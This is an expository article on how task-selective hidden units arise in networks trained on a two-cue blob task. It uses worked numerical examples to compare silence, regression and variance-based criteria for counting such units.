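# Task-selective hidden units and the limits of linear-regression tests of selectivity

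## Cued tasks, hidden units and the idea of selectivity

An artificial neural network turns numbers that describe an input into an answer. The hidden units between input and answer are artificial neurons whose activity is a single number for each input. Some networks must treat otherwise identical inputs differently depending on a context cue, the part of the input that specifies the current task. After training, some hidden units may respond under only one cue. Researchers call units tied to one task "task-selective" and use their count as a measure of how far the network has specialised. They took this practice from brain research, where physiologists classify neurons one at a time, along with a standard statistical tool, linear regression.

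Such situations are common. *Representation Learning for Continual Task Performance* (Flesch, 2022) gives the example of a shopper who looks for a certain type of fruit in a supermarket. At breakfast a few days later, the shopper wants to know something different about the same fruit, namely which pieces are ripe.

### The blob task and its network

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reduced the problem to a very small task. The stimulus is a blurred dot, or "blob", in an image of 5 by 5 pixels. Its centre takes one of five horizontal positions x and one of five vertical positions y, both numbered from −2 to 2, which makes 25 images. The correct answer is x under cue A and y under cue B. The feature that decides the answer is called the relevant dimension and the other the irrelevant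 dimension, so x and y swap roles when the cue changes. The 25 images and two cues give 50 conditions, few enough to run every one through a trained network and record each unit's response.

In a human version of the task, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked about 200 adults to decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. The right choice depended on the density of leaves in one garden and the density of branches in the other.

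The network has 27 inputs: 25 pixel values and two cue inputs, of which one is 1 and the other 0. These feed 100 hidden units, and each hidden unit computes

h = max(0, w·s + c)

Here s stands for the 25 pixel values, w for the unit's weights on them, and c for the weight from whichever cue input is on. The formula leaves out a constant bias term, which starts at zero. The "max" is the ReLU, an activation function that passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A single output unit then takes a weighted sum of the 100 hidden units' activities as the network's estimate of the correct value. Each training step adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the correct value. Flesch and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with trials from both tasks mixed together. Neighbouring blobs overlap in the image, so the pixels carry some information about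 which positions are close together.

### What a network can score while ignoring the cue

Without a hidden layer, the network's output would be a weighted sum of its inputs. The cue could then shift every answer by a fixed amount, but it could not change which feature mattered. Such a network would minimize squared error by ignoring the cue and answering with the average of the two correct values, (x + y)/2. This average changes sign across a single diagonal line on the grid, whereas the task requires two boundaries, one vertical and one horizontal.

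The diagonal boundary does surprisingly well because it is always right on congruent trials, those on which both tasks call for the same response. A blob at x = 2, y = 1 is congruent because it is positive under either cue. A blob at x = 2, y = −1 is incongruent because it is positive under cue A and negative under cue B. Excluding the nine positions where a coordinate is zero leaves 16, of which eight are congruent and eight incongruent. The boundary gives the same response to an incongruent blob under both cues, so it is right half the time on those trials and 75% of the time overall.

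Flesch and colleagues put the diagonal's accuracy at about 70%. The exact figure depends on how zeros are scored. Under their rule, a response is correct when the estimate and the true value are both above zero or both not above zero. The diagonal then gets 38 of the 50 conditions right, or 76% (72% if the estimate for the central blob falls on the wrong side of zero). All of these figures are well above chance. A network can therefore look fairly competent without using the cue at all, and detecting this requires measuring accuracy on incongruent trials alone rather than overall. People also drift towards the diagonal. In the tree experiment, participants who had practised both gardens in random alternation were more prone to use a single slanted boundary than those who had practised one garden at a time.

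### Tuning, selectivity and mixed selectivity

The vocabulary for describing single units comes from electrode recordings. A physiologist records the electrical pulses of one neuron while an animal sees stimuli or makes choices, then plots the firing rate against some feature, such as the direction of moving dots. The shape of that plot is the neuron's tuning. If the rate differs across values of the feature, the neuron is selective for that feature. Researchers who study artificial networks use the same terms, but measure a unit's activity instead of a firing rate.

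Single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that matters for flexible, rule-guided behaviour, often respond to a mixture of task variables rather than to just one. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) described such neurons and introduced the term "mixed selectivity". Mixed selectivity comes in two forms. Three invented units, each with its activity in four conditions of the blob task, illustrate the difference.

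| Unit | Cue A, blob left | Cue A, blob right | Cue B, blob left | Cue B, blob right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Linear mixed | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pure unit depends only on position. In the linear mixed unit, cue B adds 2 wherever the blob is, so the response is the sum of a position contribution and a cue contribution. No such sum can reproduce the last row, because moving the blob to the right adds 3 under cue A and nothing under cue B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* (2024) defines nonlinear mixed selectivity as selectivity with such an interaction. By that definition, even a "grandmother cell", which fires only for one combination of features, is a nonlinear mixed neuron.

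If all 100 hidden units in the blob task were pure or linear mixed, their weighted sum would still be a stimulus part plus a cue part, and the network would be limited to the diagonal. Any network that solves the task must therefore contain nonlinear mixed units. The unit in the last row, which is silent under cue B, is about as task-selective as a unit can be. A unit that responds to the blob's position under only one cue is both mixed and task-selective.

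How common nonlinear mixing is in real brains remains in dispute. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, wrote that sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix different features nonlinearly to some degree. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reported only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since the first includes any degree of mixing, while a recording study has to set a higher threshold before it counts a neuron. There may also be no natural threshold. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), the relative weights of the features vary from cell to cell, so neurons lie along a continuous spectrum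 rather than in distinct classes.

### Linear regression on five numbers

To decide whether a unit depends on a variable, researchers often turn to linear regression. Take an invented hidden unit, keep the cue fixed, and move the blob from left to right. The activities are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Regression describes them with a straight line:

activity = β0 + β1·x + residual

The position x is the predictor, the variable used to account for the activity. Its coefficient, β1, is the change in the line's height for each one-unit increase in x. The intercept, β0, is the line's height where x is zero. Each residual is the observed activity minus the line's height at that x. The usual fitting method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, which here gives β0 = 0.6 and β1 = 0.5.

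| x | Activity | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The five activities have a mean of 0.6, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 3.2. The squared residuals from the line add up to 0.7, so the line explains 2.5 of the 3.2, or 78% of the variance.

A significance test then estimates how likely a coefficient at least this far from zero would be if activity were unrelated to x. The test divides the coefficient by its standard error, which uses the size of the residuals to estimate how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample. The result is 0.5 divided by 0.153, or about 3.3. With five data points and the test's usual assumptions about noise, chance alone would produce a ratio at least that far from zero about 4.7% of the time. This is just under the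 customary cut-off of 5%, so the unit is classed as selective for x.

The test gives the right result, but the fitted line predicts an activity of −0.4 at x = −2, which no ReLU can produce. The test also treats the residuals as noise. This is partly correct for a neuron, whose firing varies from one repeat to the next. But the invented unit gives the same five numbers every time, so all of its residual comes from the bend in the ReLU.

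The procedure is the same with several predictors. Each predictor has its own coefficient, which is the change in fitted activity when that predictor increases by one and the others are held fixed. The researcher tests each coefficient separately and can then sort units by which of their coefficients are significant.

### Why researchers count selective units

Counting task-selective units is appealing partly because it turns a vague question into a percentage. Flesch and colleagues wanted to know whether networks and brains use task-specific representations or general-purpose ones that would serve any task, and the share of units tied to one task seems to measure this directly.

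A second motive is interference. If two tasks use the same units, a change in the weights that improves one may harm the other. Using different units can avoid this. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, cite recordings from monkeys that sorted morphed animal pictures under two schemes. Of the prefrontal neurons, 29% became active under only one scheme and 2% under both. They report a similar pattern in the parietal cortex of mice, and conclude that the brain divides task knowledge between independent sets of neurons.

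The monkey figures show that few neurons serve both schemes, but they do not show that learning separated the two groups. If the 29% splits about evenly between the schemes, each scheme engages about 16 or 17% of the neurons. Two groups of that size, drawn independently at random, would share nearly 3% of all neurons, which is close to the 2% in the recordings.

Giving every task its own neurons would also require a great many neurons. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each task kept its cells to itself, two or three tasks would use up the cortex, so Fusi and colleagues infer that many neurons take part in more than one task. Artificial networks can also avoid interference in other ways. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in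 Neural Networks*, trained a single classifier to sort the same faces by 40 different attributes, one after another. A module in front of the classifier rotated the representation of each face according to the cue, and a special training rule protected what the classifier had already learned. The units in that module showed mixed selectivity. Dividing units between tasks is thus one of several ways to avoid interference, and it is plausible mainly when there are few tasks, as in the blob task.

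Selective units are also easy to interpret. A unit that follows x under cue A and does nothing else can be described in one line, and we can test its role by switching it off and seeing whether performance on task A drops. Physiologists have similar hopes for selective neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), a study of monkeys that compared numbers, reports purely selective neurons alongside mixed ones in prefrontal cortex and suggests that the strongly selective ones may be important nodes of the network.

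### One word for several conditions

Studies define "selective" differently, although all of these uses assume it has a settled meaning. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) counted a unit as selective for a variable if it responded differently to that variable's values. About 22% of the units in a recurrent network, one whose units feed back on each other, were selective for both the task rule and the stimulus. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) required a significant interaction between two task variables, and 99.9% of 1,000 units passed. Those units were in a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections stay random while only the output learns. Because training had not shaped the connections between these units, a high count by this test cannot be a sign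 of specialisation.

In the blob task, two criteria for selectivity can disagree. Under the silence criterion, a unit is selective if it responds to some stimuli under one cue and to none under the other. Under the regression criterion, it is selective if its activity depends only on the relevant dimension of one task. A unit with activity x + y + 4 under cue A and zero under cue B would pass the silence criterion but fail the regression criterion, because y is irrelevant under cue A. A unit with activity x + 2 under cue A and a constant 2 under cue B would pass the regression criterion, because it follows only the relevant dimension of task A, but fail the silence criterion, because it stays active under cue B. Flesch and colleagues (2022) applied the silence criterion to network units and the regression criterion to monkey neurons. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context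 gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) requires both silence under the other cue and dependence on the relevant dimension alone, so neither example unit would count as selective.

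## How a network comes to have units that respond under one cue only

In the blob network's formula, h = max(0, w·s + c), the stimulus part w·s is the same under both cues, so only the cue weight c can make a hidden unit respond differently. If c is strongly positive under one cue and strongly negative under the other, the sum stays above zero under the first cue and below zero under the second, where the ReLU sets the unit's output to zero. Flesch and colleagues proposed in 2022 that training on both tasks produces this arrangement on its own. They call it gating, meaning that the cue switches units on or off to block irrelevant information. Older models of cognitive control also relied on gating, but their builders set the gating weights by hand.

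### Silencing a unit and removing a feature

Take a unit with a weight of +1 from cue A and −1 from cue B, and let the stimulus contribute 0.4x.

| x | Stimulus drive | Net input, cue A | Activity, cue A | Net input, cue B | Activity, cue B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
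| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

Under cue A the unit's response is linear in x, and under cue B the unit is silent for every blob. Both hold because the cue weights are larger in magnitude than the largest stimulus drive, 0.8. With cue weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the net input under cue B would reach 0.3 at x = 2. The unit would respond to the rightmost blobs under cue B and fail the silence criterion, even though its cue weights have opposite signs.

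Removing the irrelevant feature requires stimulus wiring that matches the gating, in addition to silencing. Units that are active under cue A must take their drive from x alone, and units that are active under cue B must take theirs from y alone. A unit with a drive of 0.2x + 0.2y and the same cue weights of +1 and −1 is also silent under cue B, but under cue A it passes on both x and y. With matched wiring, y still reaches the cue B units when cue A is on, but their net input is negative, so their activity is zero whatever the value of y.

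Two hidden units are then enough for the whole task. Let h₁ be the unit in the table, and let h₂ be its mirror image, with a drive of 0.4y, a weight of −1 from cue A and a weight of +1 from cue B. The output 2.5(h₁ + h₂) − 2.5 then equals x under cue A and y under cue B. The trained networks had far more units and were not constrained to any particular scheme. Even so, in the networks that learned by gating, the weights into the task-selective units lined up with the relevant feature.

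The blob network sees each stimulus in a single step, whereas an animal watches it for a while. Flesch and colleagues therefore also built a recurrent version by hand, whose units feed their activity back to themselves and so accumulate evidence. Each cue inhibits the units for the other task's feature. The irrelevant feature still builds up, but more slowly, and continued inhibition after the stimulus ends gradually removes it before the response. Both features could therefore appear in a recording made early in a trial, even if the network gates properly. Langdon and Engel, in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, found similar suppression in recurrent networks trained on a context-dependent task, where the representation of the context inhibited the irrelevant sensory representation.

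### Rich and lazy learning

A network can also solve the blob task without gating, through lazy learning, in which the hidden weights barely change. If 100 ReLU units start with large random weights, each switches on at a different boundary and responds to its own mixture of x, y and cue. A weighted sum of their activities can then fit all 50 conditions. The irrelevant feature still affects the hidden units, but its contributions cancel in the sum. In rich learning, the hidden weights reorganise around the task, and gating is one result.

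The initial weight scale, which is the spread of the random values from which the hidden weights start, largely determines which of the two occurs. A change of a few hundredths during training is small relative to a weight of 3 but larger than a weight of 0.01. Flesch and colleagues varied the scale from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each setting. The output weights changed substantially at every setting, but the hidden weights changed a lot relative to their starting values only when those values were small.

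Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were more robust to random noise added to the pixels and to the removal of principal components from their hidden-layer activity. Principal components are directions ranked by how much the activity varies along them. Flesch and colleagues found that six components accounted for 95% of the variance in the rich networks and nine in the lazy ones. The rich networks kept their top accuracy with only three of their six components, while the lazy networks needed eight of their nine. Three is about what gating should require, with one direction each for x, y and the cue.

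Rich and lazy networks learn at very different speeds, but the size of the training steps does not seem to explain the difference between the two regimes, which remained when Flesch and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold. They also started networks at the lazy scale of 3 and added a penalty on large weights, and these networks ended up in the rich regime. A network can therefore become rich either by starting with small weights or by being pushed towards them during training. This matters for comparisons with brains, because nobody assumes that synapses start with one of the two spreads of weights used in these networks.

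### Where the cue weights end up

If the rich networks learned gating, a unit with a positive weight from one cue should tend to have a negative weight from the other. Flesch and colleagues tested this by correlating the two sets of cue weights across hidden units. In the rich regime the correlation was negative on average, and especially negative among most task-selective units, where it developed during training.

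Part of that result follows from the definition of a task-selective unit. The stimulus drive is identical under both cues, so a unit that responds to a blob under cue A and is silent for the same blob under cue B must have a larger weight from cue A than from cue B. This would hold in any network, trained or not. But the definition does not determine the signs of the weights or explain the change during training, which is the better evidence for the theory.

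The task-agnostic units, by contrast, began with strong, positively correlated weights from the two cues, and the correlation was still positive at the end. Such a unit is active under both cues, so trials of task A pull its stimulus weights towards x, trials of task B pull them towards y, and the weights settle on a mixture of the two. Consistent with this, the responses of these units followed the diagonal.

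Flesch and colleagues conclude that the starting signs of a unit's cue weights probably determine which kind of unit it becomes. If the signs are random and independent, half of the units start with opposite signs and a quarter with two positive signs, so a layer would begin with plenty of candidates for both kinds. They base this conclusion on where units started and finished. Flipping a unit's starting signs and retraining the network would test it more directly.

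### Why training on one task after the other fails

All of this depends on mixing trials of the two tasks together. In their 2023 paper on Hebbian context gating, Flesch and colleagues trained the blob network on 5,000 trials of one task followed by 5,000 of the other. It learned each task in turn, but afterwards responded to trials of the first task as though they belonged to the second. The cue weights did not become anticorrelated, and no task-selective units appeared.

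Training changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. During the first block, cue B is always zero, so its weights stay at their random starting values and training does not push them below zero. Cue A is always on, so it is a constant that carries no information. When the second block begins, many of the units that learned to follow x are still active under the new cue, and training rewires them to follow y.

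To test whether the lack of gating caused the forgetting, Flesch and colleagues added gating by hand. Half the hidden units received +1 from the first cue and −1 from the second, and the other half received the reverse. The researchers then trained the rest of the network on the same blocked schedule, and the forgetting disappeared. Small changes to a silenced ReLU unit's weights leave its output at zero, so the training step does not change those weights. The units for the first task were silent during the second block, so their weights were preserved.

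### The Hebbian step

Setting the weights by hand leaves open how a learner could acquire them. Flesch and colleagues added a second kind of update after each ordinary training step. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. Write u for the inputs to a hidden unit, w for their weights and a for the unit's net input before the ReLU. The plain rule changes w by η·a·u, where η is a small learning rate, and the weights then grow without limit. Oja's rule adds a decay term that stops the growth:

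Δw = η·a·(u − a·w)

The average change in w over many trials is zero when Cw = ⟨a²⟩w, where C is the matrix of average products between pairs of inputs and ⟨a²⟩ is the average squared net input. The vector w then points along one of the principal components of the inputs. Growth is fastest along the component with the largest variance, so w settles there.

The two cues alone are enough to show the effect. Subtracting their averages turns cue A into (0.5, −0.5) and cue B into (−0.5, 0.5). If a unit starts with cue weights of 0.3 and 0.1, its net input under cue A is 0.1, and the rule changes the weights by η times (0.047, −0.051). Under cue B the net input is −0.1. Both factors in the formula change sign, so the weight change is the same. Every trial therefore raises the first weight and lowers the second, whichever cue is on, until they settle near 0.71 and −0.71. A unit that started with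 a slight preference for cue B would end with the signs reversed.

With this step in place, the network kept its accuracy on the first task through the whole second block, and its cue weights became anticorrelated. There are some awkward conditions, though:

- Oja's rule finds the cue only because the cue is the largest source of variance in the blob data. With colour images of trees this was no longer true unless the cue was multiplied by a very large number, and training was unstable even then. Restricting the Hebbian step to the cue weights solved the problem, but that presupposes that something else has already identified the cue.
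- Subtracting the average of the two cues during the first block lets in knowledge of a second task that has not yet begun. Flesch and colleagues answered this by leaving the cue uncentred in the first block and centring it only in the second.
- The two learning rates needed careful tuning, at 0.0377 for ordinary training and 0.00021 for the Hebbian step. With those values fixed, longer blocks led to more forgetting, although at twice the block length the network still did better than one without the Hebbian step.

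### A cue signal that lags behind

The Hebbian step makes blocked training work, but people go further and do better after blocked practice than after mixed practice. Flesch and colleagues model this with a "sluggish" cue, one that carries over part of its value from earlier trials:

signal today = (1 − α)·current cue + α·previous signal

Suppose α is 0.8 and a long run of task A has just ended. On the first trial of task B, the signal is still 0.8 for cue A and 0.2 for cue B, and cue A remains stronger for three trials. Blocked training contains one such switch, so the lag has almost no effect. When the tasks alternate at random, the signal stays near one half for each cue, which leaves little difference between the cues for gating to use. As α rose from 0 to 0.95, the networks trained on mixed trials moved from two correct boundaries towards the single diagonal one, and task-selective units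 became rarer.

A network with both additions, trained on 200 trials per task as the human participants were, reproduced the human advantage for blocked practice and the drift towards the diagonal after mixed practice. Flesch and colleagues chose α and the amount of decision noise to match human choices, so the agreement makes the mechanism a possible explanation of human behaviour but does not rule out others.

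### Gates without a cue

Every network so far receives its cue as a clean, separate input. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* criticises this modelling habit because it leaves little opportunity to see how a learner discovers the context. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, removed the cue. Their network has two modules, W₁ and W₂, and two adjustable gates, c₁ and c₂. Its output is c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x, where x now stands for the whole input. Training adjusts the modules and the gates together while the tasks alternate in blocks. The network's only information about which task is on, and when it changes, comes from its errors.

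The two sets of adjustments reinforce each other. A module changes in proportion to its gate, so it keeps most of what it has learned while its gate is nearly closed. A gate opens fastest when its module's output would reduce the current error, so the more a module has specialised, the more quickly its gate responds. At first, both modules relearn the current task in every block. Later, each specialises in one task, and the network switches tasks mostly by opening one gate and closing the other. Sandbrink and colleagues got this result when the gates changed faster than the modules and a penalty kept the gates positive and their sum near one. In a comparison network without these constraints, both modules went on relearning at every switch.

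Longer blocks made the modules more specialised here, for the same total training, but caused forgetting in the Hebbian network. The effect of block length evidently depends on the gating mechanism, so results from one model may not predict how longer blocks affect the number of selective units in another.

### When units specialise and when they stay mixed

Gating explains how a task-selective unit can arise, but not why some networks develop many such units while equally accurate networks develop few. Recent theory gives at least three partial answers, based on the starting weights, the range of the variables and the form of the input.

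Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, describe learning as a race between two hidden units that learn the same linear mapping, each through its own path from input to output. If one finishes before the other has properly started, no error is left for the slower one to reduce, and it stays inactive. The speed of a path depends on k = √(4s² + λ²), where s measures how strongly the input predicts the output and λ is the squared output weight minus the sum of the squared input weights. Training leaves λ unchanged, so the starting weights determine it. With s = 1, a balanced path with λ = 0 has k = 2, and a path with λ = 3 has k = 3.6. Large differences between the two paths produce specialisation, while similar paths lead both units to learn part of the mapping.

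"Specialisation" here means that one unit carries a feature while the others do nothing, which differs from responding under one cue only. Jarvis and colleagues produced a specialised ReLU network and an unspecialised S-shaped one by changing only the starting weights. This counts against earlier work suggesting that networks with S-shaped activation functions specialise and ReLU networks do not. The strongest influence was how unequal the output weights were. They used random Gaussian inputs and very simple tasks, so the numbers will not carry over to other networks. However, the blob networks also depend on their starting weights, and in a consistent direction. Jarvis and colleagues note that relatively large input weights favour lazy learning, and the lazy blob networks began with input weights far larger than their output weights.

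A second theory starts from the energy that activity uses. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, consider networks whose activity cannot go below zero and which are penalized for activity and for large weights. Suppose such a network must represent both x and y, each running from −2 to 2. It can use one unit for x and another for y, or a unit that carries x + y. Each unit needs a constant added to its drive to keep it from going negative, and that constant adds an energy penalty in proportion to its square. The separate units need a constant of 2 each, for a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. The mixed unit needs a constant of 4, because x and y can both be −2 at once, and its penalty is 16. The rest of the penalty is the same in both cases when x and y are uncorrelated, so the separate units have the lower total.

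Removing the three blobs nearest the bottom-left corner raises the lowest value of x + y to −2. The mixed unit then needs a constant of only 2, and its penalty falls to 4, so mixing now has a lower penalty than keeping the variables in separate units. The deletions also shift the averages slightly, but not enough to change the result. Whether units mix depends on whether the extreme values occur together, which they can do even when two variables are quite strongly correlated. Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact version of this condition for linear networks and then test it in nonlinear ones. In one test, a network reported which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in the region the pixel lay. The units became mixed when corners were removed from the set of combinations, but not when the diagonal was removed.

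The blob stimuli fill the whole square, corners included, so on this account x and y should have separate units. That helps to explain why wiring in the rich networks lines up with single features. The theory does not explain why the cue silences those units, because it concerns a network that must always report both variables. It also depends on the energy penalties, because the hidden units in the pixel experiment did not separate without them. Penalising connections also seems to be insufficient on its own. According to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, two earlier studies obtained modular networks by penalising costly connections, but both had to add a further regularisation or optimisation technique.

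*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) presents the theory closest to the blob task. The networks received three relevant features, four irrelevant ones and a signal for one of two contexts, and had to apply different rules in each context. Johnston and Fusi varied the input between two extremes, one in which each variable had its own direction and one in which every input unit responded to a particular combination of variables. Separate groups of units, each active in only one context, appeared mainly with the first kind of input. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), a retitled version of the same work, extends the claim to complex behaviour more generally and keeps the condition that the input must be low-dimensional.

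Whether gates form seems to depend on what the hidden layer has to do. If the input already combines cue and stimulus nonlinearly, a weighted sum can separate the tasks, so gates are largely unnecessary. If the cue arrives separately, as in the blob network, the hidden layer has to combine them. Networks with separate groups learned new contexts faster when these were related to the old ones, while networks with unstructured mixing learned unrelated contexts faster.

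With high-dimensional input, the outcome depended on how many rules the network had to learn in each context. Some networks stayed unstructured. Others separated the contexts along different directions in the activity of the whole population, without reserving a group of units for either one. Johnston and Fusi call this implicit modularity and describe it as a rotated version of the arrangement with separate groups. Such a network can separate its two tasks as cleanly as a gated one even if most of its units respond under both cues, in which case the silence criterion would count few or none of them as task-selective.

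## Counting units by their activity alone

To apply the silence criterion to the blob task, Flesch and colleagues ran all 50 conditions through the trained network and recorded each hidden unit's activity. This gives 25 numbers per unit under cue A and 25 under cue B. A unit's label depends only on which of these numbers are zero.

| | Non-zero for some blobs under cue B | Zero for all blobs under cue B |
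|---|---|---|
| Non-zero for some blobs under cue A | Task-agnostic | Task-selective (A) |
| Zero for all blobs under cue A | Task-selective (B) | Dead |

The written definition does not specify whether a response to a single blob is enough. But if a unit had to respond to every blob, some units would have no label.

In a ReLU network the criterion comes down to three numbers. Let M be the largest stimulus drive w·s that any of the 25 blobs produces in the unit, and let c_A and c_B be its cue weights. Leaving out the bias, the unit responds to at least one blob under cue A if M + c_A is above zero, and to none under cue B if M + c_B is zero or less. It is therefore selective for task A when

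c_B ≤ −M < c_A

The two cue weights can have the same sign. For example, a unit with a drive of 0.4x has M = 0.8. If its cue weights are −0.7 and −1, it is silent under cue B, and under cue A it responds only to the five blobs in the rightmost column, with an activity of 0.1. It counts as much as a unit that responds strongly to all 25 blobs.

### How many units were selective

In the rich regime, up to about 60% of the hidden units were task-selective. Flesch and colleagues also report that about 35% of the active units were task-agnostic, which would make about 65% selective. The first share is lower because its total includes dead units. If both figures describe the same networks, about 8 units in 100 were dead.

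The share of selective units was highest in the rich regime, but the initial weight scale does not affect the share before training. Because the biases start at zero, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor multiplies its net input by the same factor without changing its sign. Rich and lazy networks therefore start with the same mix of labels on average, and any later difference must come from training. In lazy networks the hidden weights barely change, so most units should keep their initial label.

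That starting mix already contains some selective units. If M equals one standard deviation of the random cue weights, each cue weight has a 16% chance of falling below −M, and 27% of units would be selective by chance. If M were two standard deviations, about 4% would be. Flesch and colleagues calculated the shares both at initialisation and after training, to make sure that the random start had not already divided the layer between the tasks.

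Lazy networks also contained units that were active in only one task. When Flesch and colleagues plotted these units' pixel weights, they found no consistent pattern, whereas the weights of selective units in rich networks aligned with the features.

A follow-up test compared the responses of selective and agnostic units with two models. In the factorised model, activity follows x under cue A and y under cue B. In the linear model, it follows the diagonal under both cues. For the blob at x = 2, y = −1, the factorised model predicts activities that differ by 3 between the cues, while the linear model predicts no difference. Flesch and colleagues averaged the activity within each group of units, calculated the difference between every pair of conditions, and regressed these differences on the predictions of the two models.

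The factorised model fitted the selective units better, and the linear model fitted the agnostic units better. Both comparisons used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and gave a z-score of 4.78, the largest it can produce with 30 networks, so both results must have held in every network. However, averaging units' activity can hide their responses to a second feature. For example, units with activities x + y + 4 and x − y + 4 average to x + 4, which looks like a pure response to x. The evidence that individual units followed one feature comes from the weight plots.

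### What the silence criterion depends on

The criterion requires exact zeros, which the ReLU produces and most other activation functions do not. The unit from the gating example, with a drive of 0.4x and a weight of −1 from cue B, has net inputs between −1.8 and −0.2 under that cue. The table shows its activity with five activation functions. Softplus and GELU are smooth functions similar to the ReLU, and GELU is common in language models. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions that level off at both ends.

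| Net input | ReLU | Softplus | Sigmoid | Tanh | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.95 | −0.06 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.76 | −0.16 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

Only the ReLU unit is silent. The other four would count as task-agnostic, along with practically every other unit in their networks. A researcher could treat small activities as zero, but the count would then depend on the cut-off. For example, the GELU unit is silent with a cut-off of 0.2 but active with one of 0.1. No small cut-off helps with tanh, because a strongly negative input produces a strong negative response.

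The same difficulty arises with neurons, which sometimes fire without any relevant stimulus and whose firing rates vary from trial to trial. Flesch and colleagues instead used the regression criterion for the monkey recordings.

The label also depends on which stimuli the researcher tries. With cue weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the example unit responds under cue B only when x = 2. A test that left out the rightmost column of blobs would label it task-selective, while a test with the full set would label it task-agnostic. Adding stimuli can show that a unit labelled dead is active, or that a unit labelled selective also responds under the other cue, but it can never change a unit's label from task-agnostic to task-selective. The blob task has only 25 images, so Flesch and colleagues could try them all. In a network that takes photographs or text as input, researchers can only check that a unit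 is silent for the stimuli they sampled.

A unit can also pass the test if it carries information about only the cue and not the stimulus. For example, a unit passes if its activity is 1 for every blob under cue A and 0 for every blob under cue B.

Johnston and Fusi used a method that does not need exact zeros. They plotted each unit as a point on a plane, using its average activity in each of the two contexts as coordinates, and then used a clustering algorithm to find groups. If the network has separate groups for the two contexts, one cluster should lie near each axis. When they applied the same analysis to the input before training, they found a single cluster. But when they sorted the input units by the difference in activity between contexts, a faint block pattern appeared, as if there were two groups. Sorting tends to produce such a pattern even where no groups exist, so a picture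 of sorted units is weak evidence of specialisation. A unit that signals only the cue also lies on an axis, which is a weakness the clustering method shares with the silence criterion.

### Measuring variance instead of silence

In 2019 Yang and colleagues proposed a graded measure based on how much a unit's activity varies across stimuli. They had trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, with a separate input to signal each task. To find a unit's task variance, they ran the network without noise on many stimuli from one task, took the variance of the unit's activity across stimuli at each time point, and averaged over time. They left out the part of each trial before any stimulus appears. The blob network has only one time step, so a unit's task variance is the variance of its activity across the 25 blobs.

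Fractional task variance compares two tasks:

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

A score of 1 means that the unit's activity varies only in task A, −1 that it varies only in task B, and 0 that it varies equally in both.

Two example ReLU units receive the same drive of 0.4x. The first has cue weights of +1 and −1. Under cue A, its activities are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 as x rises, with a variance of 0.32. It is silent under cue B, so its variance there is zero and its fractional task variance is 1. The second unit has cue weights of +0.5 and −0.5. Its activities are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 under cue A, with a variance of 0.238, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.3 under cue B, with a variance of 0.014. Its fractional task variance is 0.224/0.253, or 0.89. The second unit's one small response under cue B puts the two units in different classes under the silence criterion, although their fractional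 task variances are close.

The two methods can also disagree the other way round:

| Unit | Activity, cue A | Activity, cue B | Silence criterion | FTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue weights +1 and −1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 | Task-selective | 1 |
| Cue weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.3 | Task-agnostic | 0.89 |
| Constant under cue B | x + 2 | 2 | Task-agnostic | 1 |
| Cue only | 1 | 0 | Task-selective | Undefined (0/0) |

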